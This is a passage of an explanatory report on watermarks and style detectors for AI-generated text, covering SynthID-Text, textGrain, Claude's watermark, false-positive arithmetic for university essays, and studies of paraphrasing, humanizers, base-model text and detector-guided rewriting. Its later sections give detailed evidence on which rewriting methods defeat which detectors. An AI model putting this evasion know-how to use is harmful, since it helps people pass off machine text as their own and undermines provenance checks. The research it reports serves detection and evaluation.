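Researchers call such schemes distortion-free, but the guarantee covers only one response at a time. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a single fixed key makes repeated responses to the same prompt more alike. Someone asking for fifty different story openings might notice the similarity. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, describes a version of Aaronson's scheme that tries to restore the variety by picking one of several hidden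 sets of keys at random for each request.

### A tournament between candidate words

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues built at Google, also uses the key to decide between words the model might have chosen anyway. It does so through a knockout tournament. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gives a compact definition. The system has m secret keys, one for each round. For a candidate token x after the context c, meaning the last few tokens, it computes

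g_ℓ(x, c) = hash(k_ℓ, c, x) mod 2,

where k_ℓ is the key for round ℓ. The result is a 0 or a 1 for each token in each round. The software draws 2^m candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In each pair the candidate with the higher g advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

With two rounds there are four candidates. Suppose the pairs are "cup" against "mug" and "cup" against "bowl". In the first round "mug" has a 1 and the other two words have a 0. "Mug" therefore wins its pair, and "cup" beats "bowl" on a coin toss. In the final "cup" has a 1 and "mug" has a 0, so the model writes "cup". Averaged over all possible keys, each of the four candidates has the same chance of winning, so each word keeps the overall probability the model gave it.

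The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in the text and averages them. Without a watermark the average is about ½, and with one it is higher. How much higher depends on how often the candidates differ. In a tournament of one round, two different words give the winner a 1 three times out of four, while two copies of the same word give it a 1 only half the time. The expected average is therefore

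½ + ¼(1 − Σp²),

where Σp² is the chance that both draws produce the same word. If "cup", "mug" and "bowl" have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the average is 0.64. If one word has 99%, it is about 0.505, which a detector could hardly tell from chance. Further rounds strengthen the signal, though by less each time on average, because the surviving candidates are more often the same word.

SynthID-Text also skips the watermark when a context recurs within a response, because the same few words would otherwise push the model towards the same continuation every time. According to Nature Asia's notice of the paper, the system can run in two modes. The "distortionary" mode gives up some quality for a stronger watermark, while the "non-distortionary" mode preserves quality.

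### Whether the text gets worse

Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Google had tested the non-distortionary mode on part of Gemini's traffic, comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers. Across nearly 20 million responses, the ratings did not differ significantly. In a separate controlled study, people who compared the two kinds of answer side by side saw no difference in quality either.

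A test that large would have detected even a small general decline, but it could have missed harm confined to a minor kind of request, such as one type of programming task. Nemecek and colleagues add that Google ran the evaluation itself and published only aggregate results, and that nobody has published an equivalent test for Claude. They ran their own experiment with the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. For prose, adding the watermark made no more difference than changing the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the model's draws. For code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's.

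In this experiment, the watermark hardly marked that code, and detection was close to guessing. This was a clearer problem than damage to the code, which was the main worry of users who objected to Anthropic's announcement.

### Free choices and length

A watermark can work only where the model has a real choice of next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, and a standard line of code that adds up a list of numbers, as examples of text that leaves almost no choice. After the first few tokens, a person and a model would continue either one in the same way. In their experiment, the passages the detector missed typically contained memorised human text that the model was repeating. When they excluded the quarter of passages where the model had the least choice, the detector caught all the rest.

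Anthropic explains the limits of Claude's watermark in the same terms. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot affect the choice. Much of a computer program is equally fixed, although comments and some names can vary. Aaronson's formula gives the same result, because a token with probability 1 is chosen whatever its r is. Its r therefore averages 0.5, as in unmarked text.

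Longer texts are easier to detect because each token adds only a little evidence. The green-list score can also be written as z = (s − γ)√N / √(γ(1 − γ)), where s is the share of green tokens. If 65% of tokens are green and γ = 0.5, a 50-token answer scores only 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked texts would score at least that high. At 200 tokens the score is 4.24, and at 800 it is 8.5. A weaker signal requires far more text, so code with only 55% green tokens would need 1,600 tokens to reach z = 4, while prose with 65% would need 178.

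The same arithmetic shows why proofreading adds so little of the watermark to a text. Suppose a student writes an essay of 1,000 tokens and a model corrects 20 of them. About 490 of the student's own 980 tokens will be green by chance. Even if all 20 corrections are green, the total is 510 and z is 0.6, which is not unusual for unwatermarked text. But in a translation the model chooses every word, so Claude's translation of an essay written entirely by a human carries the watermark throughout.

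OpenAI's October 2026 figures for its watermark, textGrain, show that detection varies with the length and subject of the text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for text that allows less flexibility in word choice, such as mathematics.

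OpenAI's 2026 system catches fewer 200-token passages than the academic green-list test did in 2023, even at a much looser threshold. The green-list test used a setting that shifts probabilities heavily, whereas OpenAI has to keep the text good enough for paying users. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also used a base model, and post-training tends to concentrate probability on fewer continuations. The training that gives assistants a recognisable style may therefore also make their text harder to watermark.

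Providers can also accept weaker detection in exchange for more varied text. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), OpenAI's textGrain method combines elements of the green-list scheme with Aaronson's unbiased sampling, and sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. This reduces repetition but makes the watermark harder to detect. Mistral reports that its scheme detects 91–95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and that in its own comparison the scheme outperformed SynthID-Text and textGrain when all three reduced variety by the same amount.

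### Which companies mark their text

Google was the first to watermark AI-generated text at scale. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced the watermark for Gemini's text in May 2024. At the end of that year, the watermark was present only in the Gemini app and website. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) found no reliable sign of it in the interface that other companies' software uses to access Gemini, which matched Google's own statements. In October 2026, Google opened a detection website to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the site as a way to check online content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for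 images and videos. It may therefore not help a teacher check whether an essay is AI-generated.

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes the new watermarks as green lists that raise the scores of favoured tokens, but Anthropic says its watermark changes only the source of randomness. The company applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region, and users cannot turn it off.

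Every Claude model released since 2 August has carried the mark from launch, and Anthropic has been adding it to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark appears in the chat apps, in the programming tool Claude Code, and in text that other companies' software requests directly from Anthropic. It also appears in text from supported models used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably when a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

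Far fewer people can check for the mark than can produce marked text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups may apply for access, as may selected companies that must check their own Claude output under the Act. A university could apply, but individuals, such as a student it accuses, are not on the list.

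Outsiders have tried to confirm the watermark without the key. With fixed keys, the same preceding tokens should always favour the same words. Desyatirikov had Claude models write a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits, changing only the last digit between trials. In September 2026, the rate at which Claude Fable 5.1 picked its favourite fruit varied by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The rate varied by up to 12 points for Sonnet 5 and 7 points for Haiku 4.5, neither of which Anthropic yet listed as marked. By November, Anthropic had listed both. Sonnet 5's variation had risen to 47 points, in a pattern closely resembling Fable's, while Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no variation.

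The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence here, since a model's own bias toward certain fruits should not appear within two months. It is not conclusive, because an openly available model with no watermark varied by 59 points under the same test. Fable also refused requests with some final digits far more often than others, which could distort the pattern. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the planned result for Fable counts as inconclusive. Only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a particular response carries the watermark.

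OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but did not release it, partly because even a low false positive rate would produce many wrong flags at its scale. It changed course on 5 October 2026 in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Rijo reports that the company planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, with no global default. Business customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for select models in their own products, where it is off by default. OpenAI restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

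About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content, though the code accepts methods other than watermarks. Watermarking is harder to guarantee for models that people can download, because whoever runs the model controls the random draws and can leave the watermark out.

Each company has its own key and often its own method, so no single test can detect every AI watermark. A university that ran every essay through three companies' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly flag up to 3% of honest essays, or up to 270 of the 9,000 in the example.

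### Reading a positive or a negative result

A positive result shows that the text agrees with a particular key more often than chance would easily explain. If nobody forged the mark, a model using that key probably produced or reworked at least part of the text. Anthropic says its test cannot distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a statement itself and has Claude clean up or translate it. The statement could carry an AI mark even though every idea in it came from a person. Similarly, a positive result would not show that a student had broken a rule that allows AI for polishing.

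The result should not identify the user either. Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains information about users, organisations or chats. Nemecek and colleagues accept that the published SynthID-Text method embeds no such information, but point out that a provider could give each customer a different key and then check which one matched. Outsiders could not tell the two arrangements apart by testing, so users have to trust the company or wait for an independent audit.

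The strength of a positive result as evidence depends on the detector's threshold. Suppose half of the university's 1,000 AI-written essays came from a provider whose detector the university can use, and the detector catches 80% of those at a 1% false positive rate. It would correctly flag 400 essays and wrongly flag 90, so 18% of the flagged students would be innocent. A stricter threshold would remove nearly all the false flags but miss more short or constrained texts. Nemecek and colleagues found in September 2026 that no company had published how it calibrates its detector, which makes it hard for a university to judge how strong the evidence from a flag is.

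A negative result shows only that the detector did not find enough evidence of one key. The text may have been written by a person, by another company's model, or by the same company's model before watermarking began. Anthropic also notes that the passage may be too short, or that someone may have paraphrased it, translated it or mixed it with other writing. In the example, 9,510 essays would pass the test, including 600 written by models. A negative result would lower the chance that an essay is AI-written from 10% to 6.3%, so a student could not use it to prove innocence.

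## How far does paraphrasing defeat detectors that read style?

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording and so removes much of the style these detectors rely on. In 2023, a single paraphrase could defeat a leading detector. The best commercial detectors now withstand a single paraphrase, but rewriting guided by a detector still defeats the openly available ones. Text that comes largely from a base model gets past commercial detectors too. In these tests, the detectors' makers had no chance to retrain them in response.

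### The first results, from 2023

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, trained a model solely to reword paragraphs. They trained it on different English translations of the same novels, and it could reorder content as well as replace words. They tested it on 300-token model-written continuations of Wikipedia articles, paraphrasing each passage once and setting every detector to a 1% false positive rate. On passages by GPT-2, a 2019 model, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%.

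The other detectors had lower detection rates to begin with. Paraphrasing cut the rate for an early version of GPTZero from 13.9% to 1.2%, and for OpenAI's 2023 classifier from 21.6% to 14.8%. On passages by the newer GPT-3.5, GPTZero caught only 7.1% before any paraphrasing, and DetectGPT caught none. On GPT-3.5's answers to questions, paraphrasing hardly affected OpenAI's classifier, which caught 40.5% before and 38.1% after. The study therefore shows that paraphrasing defeated one good method, but the two public tools were already too weak to rely on.

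Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, introduced repeated paraphrasing, in which each rewrite becomes the input for the next. In their main experiments, they used it against watermarks and searches of stored output. They tested style detectors on only a single paraphrase by a much smaller model, using 1,000 news passages by GPT-2. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.598, which is close to chance. Paraphrasing had much less effect on a classifier that OpenAI built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected all the original passages and about 92% of the paraphrases. It still detected 80% when the adversary could see its scores and keep the best of ten paraphrases. These figures come from the section that describes the experiment; the paper's introduction gives larger drops, to 0.252 and 60%.

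### Why rewording changes the verdict

Almost any paragraph can be reworded in many ways that keep roughly the same meaning, and a style detector scores each version separately. The adversary needs only one acceptable version that scores below the threshold. If each paraphrase has a chance *q* of passing, and an adversary who can see the scores tries *k* of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

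OpenAI's classifier missed 8% of paraphrases. If ten paraphrases of a passage each had an independent 8% chance of escaping detection, at least one would escape 57% of the time, but the actual figure was 20%. Paraphrases of the same passage evidently tend to pass or fail together, and some passages stay recognisable however the tool rewords them.

The source of the new wording also matters, because an AI assistant that rewrites a text adds its own style. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. Human texts in the paper's collection averaged 15.0 and AI texts 14.9. After an instruction-trained model paraphrased the AI texts, their average fell to 9.3, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.87. Many of the original AI texts came from older and weaker models, so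 the paraphraser probably replaced a faint machine style with a more pronounced one.

### One rewrite against newer detectors

In the largest test of simple alterations, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran twelve detectors, four of them commercial, on text from eleven models. The texts covered eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes, poetry and scientific abstracts. The adversary in this test knows nothing about the detector and gets one attempt. For paraphrasing, they used the model that Krishna and colleagues had built. These are the shares of AI texts that six of the detectors caught at a 5% false positive rate:

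| Detector | Unaltered | One paraphrase | Some words swapped for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| OpenAI's 2019 classifier | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |

Paraphrasing seriously hurt only GLTR, and two detectors did much better on the paraphrases than on the originals. Dugan and colleagues suggest that rewording can accidentally make a text more like a detector's training data. The performance of RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model, barely changed. Swapping in synonyms is cruder than paraphrasing but hurt Binoculars far more, probably because Binoculars measures how improbable the wording is, and a slightly wrong synonym is an improbable word.

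A 5% false positive rate is too high to base accusations on. In the earlier example, 450 of the 9,000 honest essays would be wrongly flagged. ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold.

In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) applied the same 2023 paraphraser to the work of an agent running Claude Opus 5 on four kinds of task: stories, questions about supplied documents, precise writing instructions and health questions. The average AI score from Pangram 4, a commercial detector, was 77.4% before paraphrasing and 76.7% after. For stories alone, it fell from 100% to 97.4%. When the agent was asked to avoid the stylistic tells of AI prose, the overall average rose to 82%. These figures are average document scores, not detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, but they leave little doubt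 that the attack that defeated DetectGPT does not work against Pangram.

Paraphrasing a text with the model that wrote it also does little to defeat detectors. In the benchmark by Perrone and Romano described earlier, four small open models rewrote their own news, stories and web text. At a 1% false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 91.2% to 78.3% and RADAR's from 66.8% to 64.6%. When the same models rewrote human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 30.8% and RADAR 12.2%. The human origin of the content may not fully explain these lower rates, because the models also changed human texts more heavily, with a normalised edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35 for their own. All five detectors were open, and two of them caught under 3% of every kind of AI text.

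Humanizers are built to do better than an ordinary paraphrase. Shportko and Verbitsky (2025), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, put 201 AI texts through one commercial humanizer and mixed the results with 201 human texts. They compared three methods and their combinations:

- Binoculars lost the most, falling from an F1 of 0.75 to 0.55.
- A trained classifier fell from 0.76 to 0.66.
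- Five counted features, such as average word length and the variation in sentence length, fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.
- All three together did best before the attack, at 0.81, and fell to 0.67.

Shportko and Verbitsky conclude that the most accurate methods are the least resilient. But after the humanizer was applied, none of the methods did meaningfully better than a detector that flags every text, which would have an F1 of 0.67 in a sample that is half AI. The researchers also did not fix a false positive rate or check whether the humanized texts kept their meaning.

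Other humanizer results are similarly hard to interpret. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Gu and colleagues in which humanizing the style evaded five detectors 92% of the time on average. The paper gives no false positive rate for that result. It also cites the University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas, in which only one of four detectors kept working when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. An average over several detectors can therefore hide one that still works.

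### Repeating the rewrite, and guiding it

If one paraphrase doesn't evade detection, an adversary can paraphrase again or use a detector to guide the rewriting. Cheng and colleagues compared these two methods on 2,000 AI texts and 2,000 human texts of 100 to 500 tokens from a mixed collection called MAGE. In the guided version, scores from the larger of OpenAI's two 2019 classifiers influenced the rewriting model's choice of words as it wrote. The figures show how many AI texts each style detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

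| Detector | Unaltered | One paraphrase | Three paraphrases | Guided rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 58.5% | 14.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 0.3% |
| OpenAI's smaller classifier | 18.2% | 11.9% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's larger classifier (the guide) | 16.3% | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 4.4% |

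Plain paraphrasing lowered detection rates mostly in the first round. Two more rounds lowered the MAGE classifier's rate by a further three percentage points and RADAR's by two.

Zha, Min and Shanu (2025), in *PADBen*, found the same resistance in RADAR with single sentences, which are about the hardest material for any detector. They had models complete human sentences and then paraphrase the results up to three times. RADAR's AUROC was 0.79 before paraphrasing and 0.80 after three rounds, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only about 6% of the sentences in both cases, too few to be useful. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.43 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.67 to 0.57, while seven general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors stayed near chance throughout. RADAR was also poor at distinguishing paraphrases of human sentences from paraphrases of AI sentences, with an AUROC of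 0.63. This fits Perrone and Romano's results, in which the detectors' scores depended on much more than whether a model had produced the final wording.

Guided rewriting reduced detection far more than repeated rewriting did. If the university in the earlier example used the MAGE classifier and no student disguised AI text, it would correctly flag 768 AI essays and wrongly flag 90 honest ones. If every student who used AI also used guided rewriting, it would correctly flag only 142 AI essays, and the innocent share of flagged students would rise from 10% to 39%. The detector that guided the rewriting had an AUROC of 0.15, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually rated the rewritten AI texts as more human than human writing.

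The test is limited because five of the six detectors caught less than a third of the AI texts even before the attack, and the sixth had the advantage of being trained on the collection the test texts came from. Cheng and colleagues call the attack universal, but they tested no commercial detectors, so the description applies only to the open detectors they tried.

### Why an attack on one detector carries over to others

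The rewriting model was given only one detector's scores, yet the other detectors also caught less of the rewritten text. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that good detectors converge on similar descriptions of human writing because their makers all try to avoid flagging it. A text that scores as more human on one detector will therefore usually score as more human on the others.

Suppose two simplified detectors, A and B, each score a text by a weighted sum of its features, but with different weights. If a rewrite lowers A's score by one point with the smallest possible change to the features, and the two sets of weights are vectors of the same length, B's score falls by cos θ points, where θ is the angle between the vectors. At an angle of 37 degrees, B's score falls by 0.8 points, and at 90 degrees it does not fall. Real detectors are more complicated, but they behave approximately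 like weighted sums for small changes to a text.

On this account, attacks should carry over best between similar detectors, and the results roughly agree. OpenAI's two classifiers share a design and a purpose, and guidance from either reduced the other's detection rate to below 1%. RADAR was trained differently, against a paraphraser. When OpenAI's larger classifier guided the paraphrasing, RADAR's detection rate fell, but its AUROC was 0.77 both before and after. Unguided paraphrasing had raised that AUROC to 0.88, so the guidance only cancelled that gain.

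Dugan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that it will be difficult to attack a detector without knowing its type or training data. Replacing some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut Originality.ai's detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3% but left GPTZero's almost unchanged, at 66.2%. Swapping in synonyms sharply lowered Binoculars' detection rate but raised Originality.ai's. The two findings are compatible because a change that exploits one detector's peculiarity may not affect another, while guided rewriting changes properties that many detectors measure.

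It is less clear whether guidance from an open detector would work against a strong commercial one. Dhingra and Pruthi let their agent consult Pangram while revising, and the average AI score Pangram gave fell only from 77.4% to 74.8%, though they tried this on just 30 examples of each task. The agent received verdicts on whole drafts, whereas the rewriting model used by Cheng and colleagues had a score for each candidate word, so more detailed guidance might have lowered the score further. Perrone and Romano cite the 2025 system mentioned earlier, which evaded commercial detectors in use. Its developers could train it against a model that imitated a detector and was built from that detector's answers, which suggests that closed detectors are harder to evade but still vulnerable.

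### What happens to the meaning

Evading a detector does a student little good if the paraphrased essay is wrong. Sadasivan and colleagues note that how much damage a writer can accept depends on what the text is for, and that someone writing a social media post, for example, can accept more than someone writing a fake news article. Most of the studies measure the damage with an automatic similarity score, which compares numerical summaries of what the original and the paraphrase mean.

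Paraphrasing preserved most of the original meaning in two studies. Krishna and colleagues used the typical similarity between two human translations of the same paragraph as their benchmark. Even with the heaviest rewriting, 94% of the GPT-2 passages and 88% of the GPT-3.5 passages reached it. The paraphrases also kept enough of the original content that searching a database of 15 million stored AI texts for a match in content identified 80% to 97% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Perrone and Romano report average similarities of 0.95 for rewritten AI text and 0.89 for rewritten human text, on a scale where 1 is identical.

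Paraphrasing a text repeatedly changes its meaning more than paraphrasing it once. Zha and colleagues had a model paraphrase 100 human texts ten times and found that each round moved the texts a little further from the originals in meaning. Sadasivan and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well paraphrases preserved the content. With the purpose-built paraphraser, 70% of texts scored 4 or 5 after the first round and 61% did after the fifth, though the share rose and fell in between. With a general chat model, the share fell from 92% to 80%. In a separate check, a model answered questions about the passages almost as well after five rounds of paraphrasing (95.5% correct) as it did from the originals (97%).

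After five rounds of rewriting, searching stored output by content found fewer than about 60% of the texts. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the rewriting may have destroyed the original meaning, or the meaning may have survived in a form that the search did not recognise. Only the second would count as a successful evasion.

The evidence that guided rewriting preserves meaning is weaker, because only a language model rated the results. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate samples of 100 texts against their AI originals. Guided rewrites averaged about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.75 for texts paraphrased once without guidance and 4.26 for those paraphrased three times. If those ratings are right, guided rewriting evades detectors better than repeated paraphrasing does and lowers quality less. But GPT-4o rated overall quality and similarity, and a text can score well on both while getting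 important details wrong. For example, "The drug halved deaths among patients under 65" is similar to "The medicine greatly reduced deaths in younger patients", but the second sentence omits the size of the reduction and the age cutoff.

Dhingra and Pruthi tested for such losses by checking whether the rewritten answers still met the requirements of their tasks. After one pass through the 2023 paraphraser, stories remained coherent, scoring 92%, but the share of answers that followed all their precise instructions fell from 96% to 22%. The score for staying fully faithful to a supplied document fell from 82% to 1.5%, and scores for health answers fell by more than a quarter. The paraphrasing barely helped the text evade Pangram. A paraphraser trained to write more like a base model evaded it better, lowering the average AI score to 52% after five rounds and 44% after ten, but it also ruined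 the instruction-following and document answers.

The 2023 finding that paraphrasing preserves meaning holds for prose in which a reader would not notice a changed detail, but not for work that someone will check against a source or a list of requirements, including many student assignments.

### Text that never had the assistant's style

Writers can also evade a style detector without paraphrasing by using a base model, whose text lacks the signature that post-training leaves.

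Tests by Dugan and colleagues in 2024 had already shown this gap between chat and base models. At a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 95.6% of the text from the chat version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and 28.9% of the text from its base version. Binoculars caught 91.7% of the chat text and 62.3% of the base text. Base-model text can be detected, since Originality.ai caught 99.1% of the text from GPT-2, which is also a base model. Detectors do well on the models they have learned to recognise, and commercial detectors are trained mostly on text from assistants, because those are what people use. According to Dhingra and Pruthi, Pangram's technical report puts base-model text outside the detector's scope.

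Poor quality used to limit the use of base-model text to evade detectors. The base model that Dhingra and Pruthi used scored only 7% for coherence when it wrote stories by itself. But when a capable agent composed its answers largely from base-model text, Pangram's average AI score fell from 77% to 24%, while the average quality score, mostly from AI judges, fell only from 87% to 83%. The effect was strongest for stories, where the AI score fell to 6%, and weakest for health questions, where it stayed at 66% because the agent put accuracy first and wrote more of the text itself.

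## Does a watermark survive rewriting, and can it be forged?

A watermark usually survives light editing, but a thorough rewrite can hide it unless the text is long. In tests of SynthID-Text, the scheme behind Google's and Anthropic's watermarks, one ordinary paraphrase often got a text past the detector. Forging the watermark was much harder than removing it. Researchers call removal "scrubbing" and forgery "spoofing", and a design that resists one is often weaker against the other.

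### How rewriting dilutes the mark

The earlier 200-token text, in which 65% of the tokens are green and chance would give 50%, has a score of z = 4.24. If a rewrite halves the excess, leaving 57.5% green, the score also halves, to 2.12, which is too low to rule out chance. But the remaining signal adds up over a longer text. At 57.5% green, a rewritten text of 800 tokens would score 4.24 again.

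Solving the formula for z gives the number of tokens needed to reach a given score:

N = z²γ(1 − γ) / (s − γ)²,

where s is the share of green tokens after the rewrite and γ is the share expected by chance. The length needed grows with the inverse square of the surviving excess. If half the excess survives, the detector needs four times as much text. If a tenth survives, it needs a hundred times as much, which here means 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words.

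Some of the signal survives because a paraphrase keeps names, technical terms and stock phrases. A green token that is kept stays green if the preceding tokens that determine its list are also kept, while newly chosen words are green only by chance. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, therefore expected paraphrasing to increase the amount of text needed for detection rather than erase the watermark.

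Mixing marked text with human writing dilutes the signal too. If a 600-token document contains a marked passage of 150 tokens, 65% of them green, the passage alone would score 3.67, but the whole document scores only 1.84. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore built a detector that searches for the span with the highest score. It needs a stricter threshold than the ordinary test, because trying many spans makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

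### Green lists after a rewrite

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their green-list watermark on text from a small open model. Before any rewriting, the AUROC was above 0.999. After GPT-3.5 or Krishna and colleagues' model paraphrased the text, the AUROC stayed above 0.85 for texts of about 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that were 600 tokens long before paraphrasing.

Fourteen graduate students also rewrote marked passages, with prizes for those who best removed the mark while keeping the meaning. They removed more of it than either machine did, but the detector could still identify their rewrites after an average of about 800 tokens, or 600 words, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Some rewrites would have needed more text.

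The results for mixed documents are less clear. The paper's introduction gives an AUROC above 0.95 when 150 tokens of a 600-token document are watermarked, but its results section gives a figure below 0.85 for the same proportion and length.

Krishna and colleagues also tested this kind of watermark in the GPT-2 experiment described earlier. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 100% of the original passages, 97.1% after a light paraphrase and 57.2% after the heaviest one, far more than DetectGPT did.

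### SynthID-Text after a rewrite

SynthID-Text loses more of its signal to paraphrasing than some green-list schemes do. Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich note that in a paraphrase test reported in the supplement to Google's 2024 paper, the AUROC fell to 0.7 even for texts of 1,000 tokens. The ETH group then ran a stricter test on an open model, also with texts averaging about 1,000 tokens. They set the false positive rate at 1 in 1,000 and counted a paraphrase as successful only if it evaded detection and kept the meaning. Their paraphraser succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against SynthID-Text, compared with 2% and 26% against two green-list schemes.

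Suppose 500 of the university's 1,000 AI-written essays carry the watermark, and students have paraphrased all of them. If the detector still catches 10% of these essays, it correctly flags 50, misses 450, and wrongly flags 9 human-written ones. About 15% of the flagged students are then innocent. That share is far lower than in the earlier examples where students evaded style detectors.

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, tried gentler changes on 200-token texts from a small model. For each kind of change, they chose the threshold that gave the best F1:

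| Change to the text | Marked texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Up to 70% of words swapped for synonyms | 82% | 3.5% |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | 89.5% | 23% |
| Translated into Japanese and back | 71.5% | 3% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 67.5% | 22.5% |

Most of these thresholds would be useless for accusations. At a 23% false positive rate, the university would wrongly flag 2,070 honest essays. The synonym result also looks too good, probably because the swaps changed far fewer words than the 70% limit allowed. SynthID-Text normally scores each token using the four tokens before it, so if 70% of the tokens had changed at random, only about 0.2% of the five-token sequences would have stayed intact.

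Newer tests with stronger rewriting agree with the ETH result. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six watermarks on text from small open models, with detectors set to a target false positive rate of 1%. In one set of 200 texts marked with SynthID-Text, the detector found the mark in 192. After a language model rewrote the texts, the detector missed the mark in 178 of those 192, and an automatic judge rated 170 of the 178 rewrites acceptable. A more targeted method removed the mark more often, from 186 of 191 texts, but the judge rated only 49 of the results acceptable.

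*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that 58 of 59 detected SynthID-Text passages lost their mark after a paraphrase. The detector had recognised only 20% of the marked passages to begin with, so the marks were already weak. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%. These false positives probably reflect a badly set threshold, since human text has no connection to the watermark's key, but they could still lead to students being wrongly accused.

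*Vaporizer* (2026) used a stricter criterion for a successful attack than evading a detector, which may explain why its results seem to contradict the others. Its best attack on SynthID-Text succeeded only 14% of the time, but success required pushing a text's average g-value below 0.5, which is roughly the average for unmarked text. About half of all texts with no watermark would not meet that criterion. A rewrite can leave the average slightly above 0.5 and still escape any detector with a low false positive rate.

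These experiments used published versions of the schemes, mostly on small models, and live products may use different settings. Rijo's October 2026 article reports that detection of OpenAI's textGrain dropped to 17% after 25% of the words changed, a much smaller change than a full paraphrase. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a way to check a watermark without trusting the provider, tested rewriting by the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna. It limits the meaning of a positive result to "relatively intact content".

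### The trade-off between removal and forgery

The number of preceding tokens that determine each green list, usually written *h*, affects both attacks. Suppose each token has an independent 70% chance of surviving a rewrite. A token reliably keeps its colour only if it and the *h* tokens before it all survive, which has probability 0.7^(*h* + 1), or 49% when *h* = 1 and 17% when *h* = 4. By the inverse-square rule, the detector would need about 4 times as much text when *h* = 1 and 35 times as much when *h* = 4. Real rewrites often keep whole phrases, so the difference is usually smaller.

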